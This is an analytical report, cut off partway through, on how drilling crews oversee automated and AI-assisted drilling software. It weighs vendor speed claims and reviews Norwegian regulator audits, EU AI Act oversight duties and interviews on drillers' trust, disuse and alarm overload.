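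Suppliers of closed-loop control mostly report the rate of penetration (ROP). Transport Topics' *AI Promises Faster Oil Drilling and More US Crude Supply* describes a control room in Houston where staff of the contractor Nabors watched Corva software run a rig in North Dakota in 2024. The software locked out the driller and chose the settings. Rafael Guedes, Nabors' director of performance tools, estimated that it would save the driller about 5,000 commands on the well and raise the drilling speed by at least 30%. He said it let drillers turn their attention to other things.

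A US well takes roughly two weeks to drill, so 5,000 commands is about 15 an hour. Each command is a small chore, but also a chance to check how the well is responding. Neither figure shows whether the driller uses the spare time to watch the well more closely. The article also does not explain how the driller would take back control.

Nabors' *Delaware Basin Operator Improves Lateral ROP 36% While Reducing Vibration 9.7%* (2023) gives results for the same software on four horizontal sections. The 36% gain in drilling speed is relative to nearby (offset) wells, which Nabors does not describe, and counts only the time when the bit was on the bottom. A 36% higher speed shortens that time by 26%, so if the bit is on the bottom for half of the job, the crew finishes about 13% sooner.

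The four wells also had a rotary steerable system, which lets the crew steer without stopping the drill string's rotation. If the offset wells lacked this tool, some of the gain may be due to it. Crews raised their use of the software to over 80% of the horizontal section by the fourth well, but by then they also had experience from the three earlier wells.

The closed-loop system from Pason and ExxonMobil, which searches for the best setting by making small changes, has much more field data. Lai and colleagues report on its use on more than 270 rigs and 1,700 wells in 2018 and 2019. Average ROP rose by 7.2% in vertical sections and 8.0% in horizontal ones over the two years, and by 9.7% and 17.3% in the last year alone. The gains may have been larger in the last year because crews and engineers had learned to use the system better, or because customers who gained little had stopped using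 it.

The same article reports gains of 20–37% at four neighbouring wells in the Bakken, in the northern United States. These gains are about three to five times the two-year averages, which shows how far a selected case can be from the usual result. An earlier Pason study of ExxonMobil's advisory version, cited in Hart Energy's *Market Intelligence Datapoints and Drilling Rigs*, found a gain of 35% over 360 wells.

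In about 90 trials, crews drilled two wells without the system and then a third with it. According to the slides by Lai and colleagues, the average gain was 7%, and 18% in the best quarter of the trials. These results are more informative than a single success, but the system was always used on the last well. If it had no effect and crews drilled each well 4% faster than the one before because they were getting to know the rock, the third well would still be 6% faster than the average of the first two. Using the system on a randomly chosen well of the three would have removed this problem.

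Oil & Gas Journal's *Machine-learning AI enhances Permian basin drilling* draws on a March 2021 conference paper to describe field trials of software that used a learned model to recommend drilling settings. In one test, the driller ignored the recommendations for some lengths of pipe and then followed them for the next two, with the same crew and equipment. The rate of penetration rose by 19%, compared with 36% when the researchers compared another of their wells with an offset well. But the driller followed the advice for only 195 feet, which is too short to rule out a change in the rock as the cause.

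The article also reports a 31% improvement for another well, which averaged 374 feet per hour, compared with 246 for its offset wells. But 374 is 52% higher than 246, so the 31% may refer to some other measure of speed.

Wider limits on drilling settings can also increase the rate of penetration (ROP). In a JPT case study of NOV's drilling optimiser, the customer allowed the software the widest range of settings on one well and a narrower range on the next. ROP was 61% above a benchmark on the first well and 39% above it on the second. An experienced driller with the same new limits might also have drilled faster, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the software and how much from the wider limits.

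| Source | Result | Compared with | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNOC | 30–40% less engineering effort | Not stated | ADNOC |
| DigiWells | Technical sidetracks at 9% | 30%, probably the Norwegian rate for 2013–2016 | Developers for the 9%; the regulator, probably, for the 30% |
| Nabors | ROP 36% higher | Nearby wells, not described | Nabors and Corva |
| Lai and colleagues | ROP 7% higher on average | Two earlier wells in each trial | Pason and ExxonMobil |
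| Oil & Gas Journal | ROP 19% higher | Footage just before, in the same well | The trial team |
| JPT, on NOV | ROP 61% and 39% higher | A benchmark | NOV |

Drilling was also getting faster for other reasons. US contractors used a mixture of new techniques to cut about a day from the two-week average over five years, according to the research firm Kimberlite, cited in Transport Topics. Any comparison with wells from several years earlier includes some of that improvement.

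Lost time is harder to compare than speed, since somebody has to decide which hours count as lost. JPT's *Drilling Automation Saves Rig Time and Safeguards Against Human Error* reports that conventional automation in the North Sea saved up to 10% of rig time per well, partly by reducing "invisible lost time". This is the time a crew loses by working more slowly than it could, so it depends on the analyst's estimate of how fast the crew could have worked. Non-productive time similarly depends on how hours are classified. If a well takes 720 hours and the crew records 72 of them as lost, the rate is 10%. If a new reporting system labels 24 of those lost hours, spent clearing a tight hole, as routine work, the rate falls to 6.7% although nothing has changed in the well.

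Independent data can correct a company's view of its own performance. In 2019 ExxonMobil thought it was one of the better drillers in US shale, until it bought satellite radar data that tracked rigs across the Permian Basin. Jason Gahr, an ExxonMobil executive, recalled in JPT's *From Denial to Acceptance* (2026) that the company ranked near the bottom of the 20 most active drillers for turnaround time, and that some colleagues took about six months to accept this. Outsiders could use such data to check claims about how long wells take, but not claims about how well people supervised the software.

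### Apache's adviser, and what use can show

The oil company Apache developed an advisory system for its drillers with the software firm Intellicess. JPT's *Slipping Past Human Barriers to Change* reports that the system performed well in a pilot on two rigs, that Apache then installed it on seven, and that it later reached 20. The article gives no figures for speed or cost. *Improving Drilling Performance by Leveraging New Data Aggregation and Visualization System* (Behounek, 2016), a set of slides on the underlying data system, listed six rigs and showed a question mark for the estimated value to Apache. JPT's *AI, Influencers, and Grit* later presented the project's success as "full adoption" after eight years.

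Adoption is an achievement, given that crews' first reactions ranged from curiosity to resistance, but it does not measure how good the advice was. At Apache, drillers used the system less when engineers did not encourage them. Hart Energy's *Technology must meet people's needs* describes an older tool that reduced rotating hours by 20% even though its graphs were unusable half the time. Crews abandoned this helpful tool once close supervision by engineers stopped, and performance then declined. High use would therefore have partly reflected pressure from supervisors.

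An acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that the driller follows, has the same weakness. Two crews could each receive 1,000 recommendations, 40 of them wrong, and both accept 95%, even though one crew checks the advice carefully and the other rejects one in twenty at random.

| | Crew that checks | Crew that rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 946 | 912 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 4 | 38 |
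| Good advice rejected | 14 | 48 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 36 | 2 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |
| Share of wrong advice caught | 90% | 5% |

A manager who sees only the acceptance rate cannot tell these crews apart. Setting a target for the rate would make matters worse, because even if the careful crew accepted every good recommendation, it would have to accept at least 16 more of the wrong ones to reach 98%.

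To tell the crews apart, someone has to judge the advice they accepted as well as the advice they rejected. For each crew, an engineer could review all 50 rejections and a random 100 of the 950 acceptances, without knowing which were which. The engineer would expect to find about four wrong recommendations among the 100 acceptances from the crew that rejects at random, and probably none among those from the crew that checks. The engineer would also need measurements that the software did not use.

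Another test uses sensor faults that occur on working rigs. Maintenance staff record when they replace or recalibrate a failed sensor, so the company could review the hours before each repair and count how often the crew followed advice that depended on the faulty reading. It could also insert an occasional recommendation that is inefficient but harmless, such as an unnecessarily low weight on the bit. Crews may be less alert to slow drilling than to danger, so their responses would be only a rough guide to how they would treat hazardous advice.

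The results of overrides, when a driller rejects advice or takes back control, are harder to interpret. Drillers are more likely to reject advice when the well already looks wrong, so more problems may follow rejections than acceptances even if every rejection was sensible. A crew that refuses extra weight on the bit may also drill more slowly but avoid a stuck pipe, and the records will include only the slower drilling. Reviewers should therefore judge each override on the readings available at the time, before they learn the outcome, and compare it with accepted advice in similar conditions.

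Response times can help identify automatic approval but do not prove it. Apache's trainers observed that, after a few days with the system, most drillers could predict what it would suggest when drilling went badly. A driller who approves good advice within two seconds may have already reached the same conclusion, or may not have looked at the advice at all. Only drillers' responses to wrong advice would distinguish the two cases.

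## What regulators require, and what inspections found

Safety inspectors check whether crews using new drilling software had the screens, training and time to notice when it was wrong, while field trials measure how fast crews drilled with it. The most detailed public inspections come from Norway, where the regulator has examined automated drilling on individual rigs and across the offshore industry.

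### Norway's duties

Most Norwegian petroleum rules are performance-based. They set the required result, and the company chooses how to achieve it and must document that its solution works. Carlsen's *Digital Technology*, a presentation by a director of the regulator Havtil, also describes the rules as technology-neutral. The same duties therefore apply to a kick alarm whether it uses machine learning, a physical model or a fixed limit.

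| Subject | What the company must achieve | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers | Barriers that detect and stop a developing accident, with enough independence between them | Management Regulations, section 5 |
| Displays | Staff can get the information they need and act on it simply and quickly | Facilities Regulations, section 21 |
| Alarms | Staff can notice each alarm and respond in the time that safe operation requires | Facilities Regulations, section 34a; Activities Regulations, section 31 |
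| Competence | Staff have the skills to do the work safely | Activities Regulations, section 21 |
| Workload | Work that avoids harmful strain and makes dangerous mistakes less likely | Activities Regulations, sections 33 and 35 |
| New technology | Tests against set criteria, showing that the technology can meet the rules | Facilities Regulations, section 9 |

DNV relies on the duty on barriers when it argues, as described earlier, that a person must be able to detect danger without the software's help. Inspectors look for the same independence in other safety systems. Havtil's *Okea Brage safety instrumented systems and the company's follow-up of SIL*, for example, lists deficiencies in the independence of the emergency shutdown system on the Brage platform.

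Norwegian inspectors record a "nonconformity" when they can establish a breach of the rules, and an "improvement point" when they suspect one but lack the information to prove it. For serious breaches, the regulator can issue a binding order with a deadline.

Havtil has also sent companies a letter about AI, *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)*. Havtil asks that managers, the staff who buy or run AI systems, and employees' representatives all know the letter's contents. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work at Havtil, describe limited knowledge of AI's possible consequences and more uncertainty about AI than about other technologies.

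### When the EU's AI Act would apply

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses over-reliance. Suppliers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. On a rig, a button that simply halted the pumps might not meet the safe-stop requirement, because it could start a kick.

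Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that those people must catch.

These duties probably do not cover most drilling-advice software, because they apply only to high-risk AI systems. The Act defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, so a friction model that only solves equations written by engineers may not qualify. An AI system is high-risk either as part of a regulated product or because of its use.

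The product route covers safety components of products that need an outside assessment under certain EU laws. The laws on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres look relevant, but both exclude equipment on mobile offshore units, and the pressure law also excludes blowout preventers. Equipment on land rigs and fixed platforms is more likely to be covered.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of gas, but it does not mention drilling. Software that recommends a faster drilling speed would be hard to fit into that category. The case for including a kick detector on a gas well is stronger because its purpose is safety, but "supply" may not cover drilling. The list also includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. A program that scored drillers on how often they followed its advice could therefore be high-risk even if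 the advice itself was not.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Most of them will not apply to a system already on the market by then unless its design later changes significantly. For drilling software with frequent small updates, somebody will have to decide when those updates together amount to a significant change.

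Norway is not an EU member, so the Act becomes binding there only after Norway and its partners add it to the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement and Norway passes a law to implement it. The government put a draft law out for consultation in 2025. But Norway has long held that the EEA Agreement does not cover its continental shelf, where the offshore rigs work, so the government may have to extend the Act to the shelf separately. For now, the petroleum rules matter far more to a Norwegian driller.

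### Real-time monitoring in the United States

The main US offshore rule on this subject, from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, requires "independent, automatic, and continuous" monitoring of data when a company drills with a blowout preventer on the seabed, from a floating rig, or at very high pressure and temperature. The system must record the state of the preventer's controls, the circulating mud and, where tools are installed, conditions at the bottom of the hole. The company also needs a plan that covers the qualifications of the people watching the data, how they contact the rig, and what happens if the link fails.

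The original 2016 rule required companies to be able to monitor the data onshore. A 2019 revision removed that requirement, and the regulator now leaves the arrangement largely to the company's plan. The rule sets no limits on alarms and doesn't require companies to explain how a driller would recognise bad advice. Separate rules on safety management require hazard analysis, training and control of changes, which could cover a software update. None of this applies to wells on land, where companies ran most of the US field trials described earlier.

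### Transocean Enabler, 2021

The first of the detailed Norwegian audits took place in October 2021 on the Transocean Enabler, a floating rig drilling for Equinor. It examined automated drilling control (ADC), the Norwegian industry's name for systems that assist the driller or automate parts of drilling. The systems used conventional automation and physical models, and the audit did not examine machine learning. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report of an audit of technology development and the use of digital* (2021), published under Havtil's former name, draws on 13 interviews, company documents and demonstrations on board. The auditors found six nonconformities.

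One concerned Equinor itself, which had made ADC a condition of the drilling contract but had not checked whether Transocean was managing the risks. Equinor measured Transocean partly on speed and on efficient use of the automation. This gives a contractor a reason to keep the automation running when a driller would rather switch it off, and some interviewees did think the threshold for taking manual control was high.

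The second nonconformity was about training. People who joined after the systems were installed received little practical instruction, such as simulator training. Transocean relied on training on the job but had not set out what it should cover or when it should happen. It also did not require temporary staff to know these particular systems. A newcomer might operate the automation well on an ordinary day without having learned how it behaves when a sensor fails.

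The third nonconformity was that Transocean could not produce the analyses of its screens that the auditors asked for. Drilling staff had helped shape the design in workshops, which the auditors praised. But nobody had analysed how the finished system might mislead a driller on this rig, and people on board were largely unaware of the risks of switching between automatic and manual control. A driller could take over without knowing which functions the software had stopped performing.

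The fourth was workload. The auditors saw 28 small performance measures that timed individual operations in minutes and seconds, with results presented daily in meetings. Staff and supervisors told them that the measures created time pressure that affected safe working. If a driller spent an extra 30 seconds studying the flow at each of 60 connections, the measures would include the extra half hour but no credit for catching a kick early.

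Drillers also sat at the controls for three to six hours at a time, and sometimes for a whole shift. Transocean had no guidance on the maximum time, so relief depended on the driller's and supervisor's judgement and on whether anyone competent was free. Interviewees said that the strain could affect their vigilance. In the checking model described earlier, reduced vigilance would mean fewer checks and fewer errors caught.

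The fifth problem was the procedures. The local instructions left out both the early kick detection system and a digital record of the drill string's length, which the crew used alongside the old spreadsheet. People disagreed about who was responsible for this record, although an error in it would also give the software the wrong bit depth.

The sixth nonconformity was the lack of any alarm analysis. Transocean could not show that drillers could notice and respond to the alarms in time, either when it introduced the automation or afterwards.

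The software had received about 300 updates, fixes and improvements since installation. Staff had mostly assessed whether an update might disrupt the software, and the documents did not show how they had handled its effect on drilling. The auditors classed this as an improvement point because they could not establish whether there had been a breach. If the updates were spread evenly from December 2017, the date of the earliest test listed in the audit's documents, there were about three every two weeks, and a driller returning from four weeks' leave would have faced about six. Most may have been trivial, but a driller learns when to trust software by watching it work, and an update can make that experience outdated without any visible sign.

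### Askepott, 2022

Five months later, the same regulator inspected the Askepott, a mobile rig that KCA Deutag operated for Equinor. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022) is based on 14 interviews on the rig and in its support centres. It lists seven nonconformities and gives more detail about what drillers saw on their screens.

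The rig used Novos, NOV's software for automating sequences of drilling tasks, on top of an existing control system. The two systems had separate screens and alarms and displayed some of the same information differently, including the weight-on-bit setting. Drillers often had to enter related values in both. They described error messages and unexpected actions that were hard to understand, and had difficulty predicting what a correction would do.

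Some said they had lost their "feel" for the well, or found it harder to "remember" it, when they were monitoring instead of drilling. This is the loss of situation awareness that the theory predicts, though the auditors did not test it.

The crew switched to manual control when in doubt, or when the automation was too slow to meet their performance targets, which KCA Deutag measured to two decimal places. On the Enabler, by contrast, interviewees described reluctance to take manual control. Targets can evidently push a crew toward manual control or away from it, depending on whether they reward speed or use of the software, but neither kind of target helps the driller judge whether the software is right.

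Other companies' programs could run inside Novos but could not use its alarm system. If one of them detected a dangerous deviation, the driller depended on a phone call from the onshore centre. The rig also had pipe with a data cable inside, and engineers onshore turned much of the data it carried into advice for the driller. KCA Deutag's hazard study covered the loss of the signal as a technical failure, but did not consider what would happen to the advice if readings dropped out or became unreliable.

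The company had recognised in an earlier risk assessment that drillers' workload could lead to mistakes. It then cancelled two of the planned remedies, a human-factors analysis and a measure on switching from automatic to manual control. It also marked a known problem with the screens as closed because the supplier had assured it that future versions would fix the problem.

Equinor itself failed in qualification, the process of testing whether new technology meets the rules. It bought Novos before starting that process, and planned to evaluate it on three rigs before installing it more widely. At least eight facilities adopted Novos even though those evaluations never happened.

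### Statfjord B, 2023

Equinor had moved some of the monitoring on Statfjord B, a fixed platform, to an onshore centre run by the service company SLB, while Archer supplied the drilling crew. Havtil's *Rapport etter tilsyn med integrerte operasjoner (IO) på Statfjord B* (2024) is about this division of work rather than automation, but it is relevant to oversight because an onshore engineer is often the second person who might notice a kick or a bad recommendation.

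Havtil's English summary, *Equinor Statfjord B integrated operations*, lists four nonconformities. They concern information and monitoring between the platform and shore, responsibilities, competence, and continuous improvement. Offshore staff told the auditors it could take a long time to contact the onshore centre, even in critical situations. Several did not know whether the engineers there were also supporting other platforms.

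Onshore staff at times worked for several facilities at once and missed compulsory meetings as a result. During certain operations they could sit at their workstations for up to ten hours. These staff included data engineers, whose job included watching the volume of mud at the surface for signs of a kick. Equinor had told the regulator after an earlier audit that each data engineer would support only one platform, but it had decided otherwise for Statfjord B, using a workload guideline that the staff concerned had disputed.

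Communication had also moved from radio towards Microsoft Teams, so people who walked around the platform during their shift missed information. The auditors asked for any human-factors studies of the onshore monitoring jobs and received none.

### Shared findings and local ones

| Subject | Transocean Enabler | Askepott | Statfjord B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-factors analysis | No screen analyses | Planned analysis cancelled | None for onshore monitoring staff |
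| Training | Weak for newcomers and temporary staff | Courses taught on unfinished software | Staff could not practise some of their extra tasks |
| Workload | 28 timed measures; hours in the chair | Timed measures; no guidance on chair time | Several platforms at once; up to ten hours at a desk |
| Roles and procedures | Unclear responsibility for pipe record | No instructions for supervising the running system | Tasks reassigned informally |
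| Alarms | No analysis | Too many standing alarms | Not a finding |
| Particular to the site | About 300 software changes | Novos's separate alarms | Difficulty reaching the onshore centre |

The first four subjects recur on all three sites, with three different contractors, which suggests that the causes go beyond one badly run rig. But Equinor was the operating company every time, so the pattern may partly reflect how one company introduced new ways of working. In its letter *Bekymringsmelding vedrørende integrerte operasjoner/ IO-modellen* (2024), the Norwegian trade union SAFE says that a consultant's report on Equinor's drilling contracts also described pressure from progress and performance targets.

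The evidence for the findings varies in strength. A missing analysis shows that a company did not check whether its screens could mislead people, but the screens may still be good. The evidence of mismatched displays on the Askepott is more direct, because the inspectors saw them themselves. Accounts of fatigue and lost "feel" come from a small number of interviews, and the reports do not include the number of people who gave each account.

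None of the auditors counted how often drillers accepted bad advice. The audits found conditions at particular sites that could make checking worse. They mostly concern conventional automation, so they cannot show whether a learned model would make drillers more or less careful.

### How many alarms a driller can handle

Alarms, at least, have numerical benchmarks. Most come from guideline 191, published by the British-based equipment users' association EEMUA, and the international standard IEC 62682. Both treat an average of about one new alarm per person every ten minutes as acceptable in steady operation, and about one every five minutes as the most a person can manage. Over a 12-hour shift, those rates amount to about 72 and 144 alarms. After an upset, more than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood.

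MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* gives a looser benchmark for shipping, fewer than 30 alarms an hour, and reports that fewer than half the ships studied met it. The study counted alarms across whole ships, so the benchmark does not apply to a single driller.

A standing alarm is one that stays active for a long time. It can hide a new problem, because an alarm that is already on cannot come on again when the well starts to flow. EEMUA suggests a limit of ten alarms that have been active for more than 24 hours, and the limit in the IEC standard is five.

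These benchmarks come from onshore process plants. A driller runs machines as well as monitoring a process, and the work changes from hour to hour, so the right numbers for a rig may be different. The benchmarks also don't distinguish real alarms from false ones. A kick detector could stay well below one alarm every ten minutes and still have nearly all its alarms be false, as the earlier false-alarm calculation showed.

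### The audit of 42 driller's cabins

In 2024, Havtil asked all ten drilling contractors on the Norwegian shelf for information on the alarms in 42 driller's cabins. The survey was much broader than three inspections, but Havtil worked mainly from documents and did not visit the rigs. *Rapport om alarmhåndteringssystemer i borekabin* (Embergsrud, 2026) summarises the results.

The main result is that hardly anyone knew how many alarms drillers were getting. Only about ten cabins (24%) used a tool to analyse the alarms. Others had a tool they had never used, or one that no longer worked properly. Some cabins had as many as eight monitoring systems besides the drilling controls, for example for gas or video. No company had a tool to count the alarms from those systems that had their own.

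Embergsrud therefore gives no alarm rate for individual cabins. Among the few that sent data, most met their own limits for new alarms in normal operation, though some reported large numbers of alarms within a short time. Most exceeded their own limits for standing alarms, and some had high-priority standing alarms. One set of company limits allowed 10 standing alarms of medium priority and 80 of low priority, many times what either standard suggests. An earlier set of slides, Dørum's *Tilsyn med alarmhåndteringssystemer i borekabin*, states more broadly that most companies that tracked their alarms had more than their own rules allowed.

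The problem is probably worse than these data suggest. The companies that had set limits were the same ones that had tools to measure alarms, so the cabins missing from the data are likely to be those where nobody was managing the problem. Data from ten rigs and platforms also suggested slightly more alarms when crews were running pipe in or out of the well than during drilling, but the sample is too small to be sure.

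Workload had also received little attention. Only 13 of the 42 facilities had carried out a human-factors analysis since entering operation, and several had upgraded their drilling controls without doing a new one. Some companies that had studied workload had left out their high alarm rates. The people responsible for the working environment and those responsible for the alarms seemed to work separately.

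Fixed platforms did worse than floating rigs. On a fixed platform, the operating company owns the drilling equipment and the contractor runs it, and Embergsrud suggests that this may have left responsibility unclear. No operating company had checked whether its contractors had a system for managing alarms.

Companies reported few incidents directly linked to alarms, but said that crews sometimes overlooked alarms, especially when many went off in a short time. The low number is weak evidence that missed alarms rarely contribute to incidents, because a company that keeps no alarm records would have trouble establishing afterwards that a driller had missed one.

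### What companies changed afterwards

After the Enabler audit, Equinor told Havtil that it was increasing its checks on all its contracted rig owners. It was still making this change when inspectors reached the Askepott. Havtil ordered the contractor Odfjell to set alarm limits suited to each fixed platform, make sure drillers could respond in time and establish a maintenance programme for the alarms, all by 1 September 2025.

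The clearest documented improvement is in onshore support. In January 2023, before the Statfjord B audit, the regulator ordered Equinor to deal with local risks in onshore support. Havtil inspectors who visited the Njord A platform in 2026 found that roles were mostly clear, unlike in earlier audits. Equinor had moved fewer jobs ashore from that platform and had no plans to move more.

The network link to shore had no emergency power, so a shutdown triggered by a gas detector would cut off the onshore centre just when the crew might need it. The crew could still monitor gas and mud volume from the platform. Equinor had put an extra data engineer on the night shift and set rules for when to stop work if the data failed, and a technical repair was due soon.

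In June 2022 the regulator ordered Equinor to draw up proper criteria for testing and using Novos. Havtil's *Order to Equinor technology development and use of digital well planning* (2025) reports that more than three years later the qualification had not progressed and Equinor still classed the software as "ready for first use", although more rigs had installed it. Havtil called this a serious breach and ordered the company to show that Novos could meet the rules before any more rigs used it, with a deadline of 1 June 2026.

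Another operating company, Vår Energi, had decided that Novos needed no qualification. It told inspectors in December 2025 that the industry had used the software since 2017, and Havtil found that it had relied on the suppliers' assessments and on other companies' good experience. But the experience at Equinor, a major user, had never been evaluated as planned. Havtil's *Vår Energi risk assessment and qualification of automated drilling operations* (2026) records an order requiring Vår Energi to set its own criteria and show that its automated drilling systems meet them before it uses the systems.

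## What drillers, engineers and developers say

Norwegian inspectors found missing analyses and unmanaged alarms, but audits rarely show why one crew switches a system off and another trusts it completely. Interviews can reveal people's reasons, workarounds and disagreements. They are a poor guide to how common a problem is, because researchers choose a few people who know a particular project. Even a random sample of 12 drillers would have a 7% chance of including no one affected by a problem that troubles one driller in five. Interviews also can't establish that poor training, for example, caused a mistake, because there is rarely a similar crew with better training to compare. Most of the studies below concern conventional automation.

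### Usable systems that crews switch off

*Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective* (Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen, 2023) reports interviews with 27 professionals about two drilling-automation projects. The interviews were part of a project commissioned by Norway's petroleum regulator. The interviewees came from the operating company, the rig, the suppliers and the service companies, and included human-factors specialists. Both automation projects involved decision support and partly automated monitoring of drilling measurements, and one also put robots on the drill floor. Holen and colleagues do not mention machine learning in either.

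Interviewees described crews switching off automation that was fully adequate for the job. Several interviewees had trouble understanding what a system was doing and how it calculated its results. Holen and colleagues suggest that crews switched the automation off because of low understanding or low confidence, though some crews may have had good reasons that nobody mentioned.

The same lack of understanding made handovers difficult. When a system reached its operating limits, it turned itself off, and the person in charge had to decide what to do next without knowing clearly what it had been doing. Interviewees thought useful automated help with that decision was still a long way off.

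"Too many alarms" was a common complaint. New systems brought new alarms, which people found hard to interpret, and project budgets did not always cover integrating them with the old ones. In some cases, one company supplied the screens in the driller's cabin, another the process control and a third the robot, each with its own logic. Some developers had little interest in cooperating because they wanted to protect their products. One project avoided many of these problems by using a single supplier. Using one supplier makes the screens more consistent but may leave the driller without an independent system to check against.

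Drillers at Equinor described a similar accumulation of screens. *How changes in the drillers control cabin affect the driller* (Gabrielsen and Fernander, 2025) lists nine drillers and five assistant drillers interviewed or observed on four rigs, plus three drillers and one assistant interviewed onshore. *Equinor explores changes to driller's cabin design to boost performance* (Whitfield, 2025) reports that drillers had 9 to 12 screens around the chair, and that one remembered starting with four. New technology usually came with its own screen. Some screens were too far from the chair to read, and others were in front of the blowout preventer's control panel or the emergency exit. Drillers found it hard to pick out the most important information.

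Shashi Talya, who managed drilling automation at the supplier Halliburton, said in JPT's *Societies Tackle Human Challenges of Automation* that the driller still has manual tasks to do while also working out when the automation needs help. Moving the work to a remote centre could make this harder if one person had to follow the same amount of information from each of several rigs.

Human-factors specialists told Holen and colleagues that projects often brought them in for the last 10% of the work, when it was too late to change the basic design. Training also came late. Some suppliers' staff thought robots made training unnecessary, and crew rotations sometimes left untrained people using the systems offshore. In an earlier project, developers built a pipe-handling robot without involving its users enough. The drilling crew refused to use it, and it was sent back to shore.

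### A crew that trusted too much

Gunhild Sætren, then at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, found nearly the opposite problem on an offshore installation. Sætren's doctoral thesis, *Safety during changes* (2016), draws on 43 interviews and on observations offshore and onshore. The crew was adopting an automated version of a previously manual drilling method to reach oil that conventional drilling could not.

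The crew accepted the technology, which made the project a success by the usual standards of change management, but Sætren thought they trusted it too much. They had confidence in their managers and believed that the developers understood their work, so they saw little risk and asked few questions. The change ended in a serious incident, which Sætren attributes partly to this lack of questioning.

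Sætren compared the crew's answers with a theory of how organisations in dangerous industries avoid accidents, which recommends trained scepticism, and concluded that the crew were overconfident. The crew did not describe themselves that way. Holen and colleagues based their report of disuse on more direct descriptions. Interviews probably reveal disuse more easily than overconfidence, because a driller who switches a system off knows it and can explain why, while one who failed to check a reading may never learn that they missed anything.

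Over-reliance and disuse can occur with the same system. A crew may trust it at first because they trust the manager who bought it, then ignore it after months of false alarms. On the same shift, a driller who finds the software confusing may turn it off, while a colleague assumes it will prevent any mistake. People who cannot tell when the system is right have to judge it by something else, such as its reputation or how annoying it is. A campaign to increase trust might therefore reduce disuse only by encouraging over-reliance.

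### What the developers did not know

To find out whether the crew's trust in the developers was justified, Sætren, Hogenboom and Laumann (2016), in *A Study of a Technological Development Process*, interviewed seven people who had designed the system or managed the project. They worked for the operating company, the main contractor and the main subcontractor. Asked whether the team had understood the drillers' work at the time, one developer said that before the actual drilling "we knew little of that".

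The developers had tested the equipment thoroughly and considered noise, lighting and walkways, but they had not analysed how people would operate the new system. One interviewee replied "If they had what?" when the researchers asked whether the people who did the hazard study had human-factors skills.

Drillers took part in the project but had no chance to influence the design of the driller's screen. A driller attended an early safety workshop, but the subcontractor designing the screen did not. Drillers later helped write the procedures, after the product was finished. The screen gave no warning when someone entered unusual values, and one developer called its user-friendliness "very poor".

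The developers also misjudged who the users were. Sætren (2014) notes in *Effects of insufficient human factors focus in a design phase* that the project counted mainly the contractor's own specialists as users, and to some extent the drillers and supervisors. It left out the rest of the drilling crew, who had two days of classroom teaching on how to rig up the equipment. Drillers had three days in a simulator that only partly resembled the real equipment. Both courses took place several months before drilling began.

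Two mistakes followed from this. In one, a driller did what would have been correct in conventional drilling but was wrong with the new system. "He was thinking conventional," a developer explained. In the other, a crew member opened a valve, which shut the system down and could have lost them the well. Years of experience, rather than bad advice, led both people to the wrong action, because automation had changed which manual actions were safe.

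Sætren and colleagues link the design decisions to an evacuation of the platform, which stayed closed for several months, according to Saghafian and colleagues. They argue that an analysis of the crew's tasks could have revealed the valve mistake in advance. This is plausible, but there was no similar project with such an analysis to compare it with. Hindsight may also have made the warning signs seem clearer to the developers than they were at the time.

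### Help, or a test of control

JPT reports that when Apache introduced its advisory system, some wellsite supervisors saw it as a way to improve their rig's performance and learn more, while others saw it as a test of their control over the operation and resisted it.

The resisters had some reason to object, because Apache had designed the system so that drillers could choose settings "with less input from wellsite supervisors and engineers". Supervisors who were happy to leave the settings to the driller had little to lose, but those whose standing depended on choosing them would now have every choice compared with the software's, as already happened to directional drillers.

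Drilling engineers were divided too. Some liked that the system saved them time by drafting a plan for the next section of the well. Others objected that it was taking over their work, including the daily drilling plans. Apache responded by letting engineers set the criteria for choosing the comparable wells that the system used to predict conditions and judge what counted as good performance. This kept them involved and gave them influence over the advice, since an unsuitable set of wells could make a poor setting look normal.

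One driller didn't try the system at first because he was afraid of breaking something, but he became a regular user after reassurance and training. Other drillers had been told to ignore the engineers testing it, but within days they were helping to fix problems without being asked.

A rig supervisor complained that the driller needed to be able to ignore mild stick-slip. The developers quickly changed the threshold, and the supervisor began to see the advice as support. The change was a sensible response to a specific objection, but the supervisor's satisfaction does not show that the new threshold was right. The developers would have needed records of bit damage to find out.

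JPT's account is based on a technical paper about how to get the system adopted, so it treats reluctance mainly as an obstacle. It gives no cases in which a reluctant supervisor turned out to be right about the advice.

### Watching a well from shore

Advice becomes harder to judge when it comes from someone the driller has never met. In 2004 and 2005, researchers from the University of Aberdeen and BP studied onshore operations centres in Norway and the United Kingdom. They conducted 25 interviews, observed the work for three months and measured the attitudes of 33 people involved in a pilot centre for BP's Andrew platform. The pilot tested remote work by people rather than automated advice, moving three monitoring and support jobs ashore to free up beds on the platform.

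People who moved ashore lost information that the data links didn't carry. Offshore, a mud logger could tell that something had changed by hearing the pump counters or feeling the rig move. Explaining things was also harder from shore. One engineer asked a colleague offshore to check some equipment, but the colleague couldn't understand the request, which a photograph would have made clear. Staff also missed playing snooker or watching television with the crew off duty. In interviews across the Norwegian petroleum industry in 2018, people said that much of their learning happened through such informal contact.

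Working onshore also had advantages. One person in the Andrew centre thought the view was better there because the offshore cabin usually had no window, while the centre had cameras on the drill floor. Onshore specialists could also look at a tool failure immediately, whereas before it might have taken them two or three days to see the data.

To measure attitudes, the researchers asked people to sort 76 statements by how strongly they agreed with them. Three groups emerged:

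- Fifteen people, mostly onshore, believed in the centre's success and tended to overlook its side effects.
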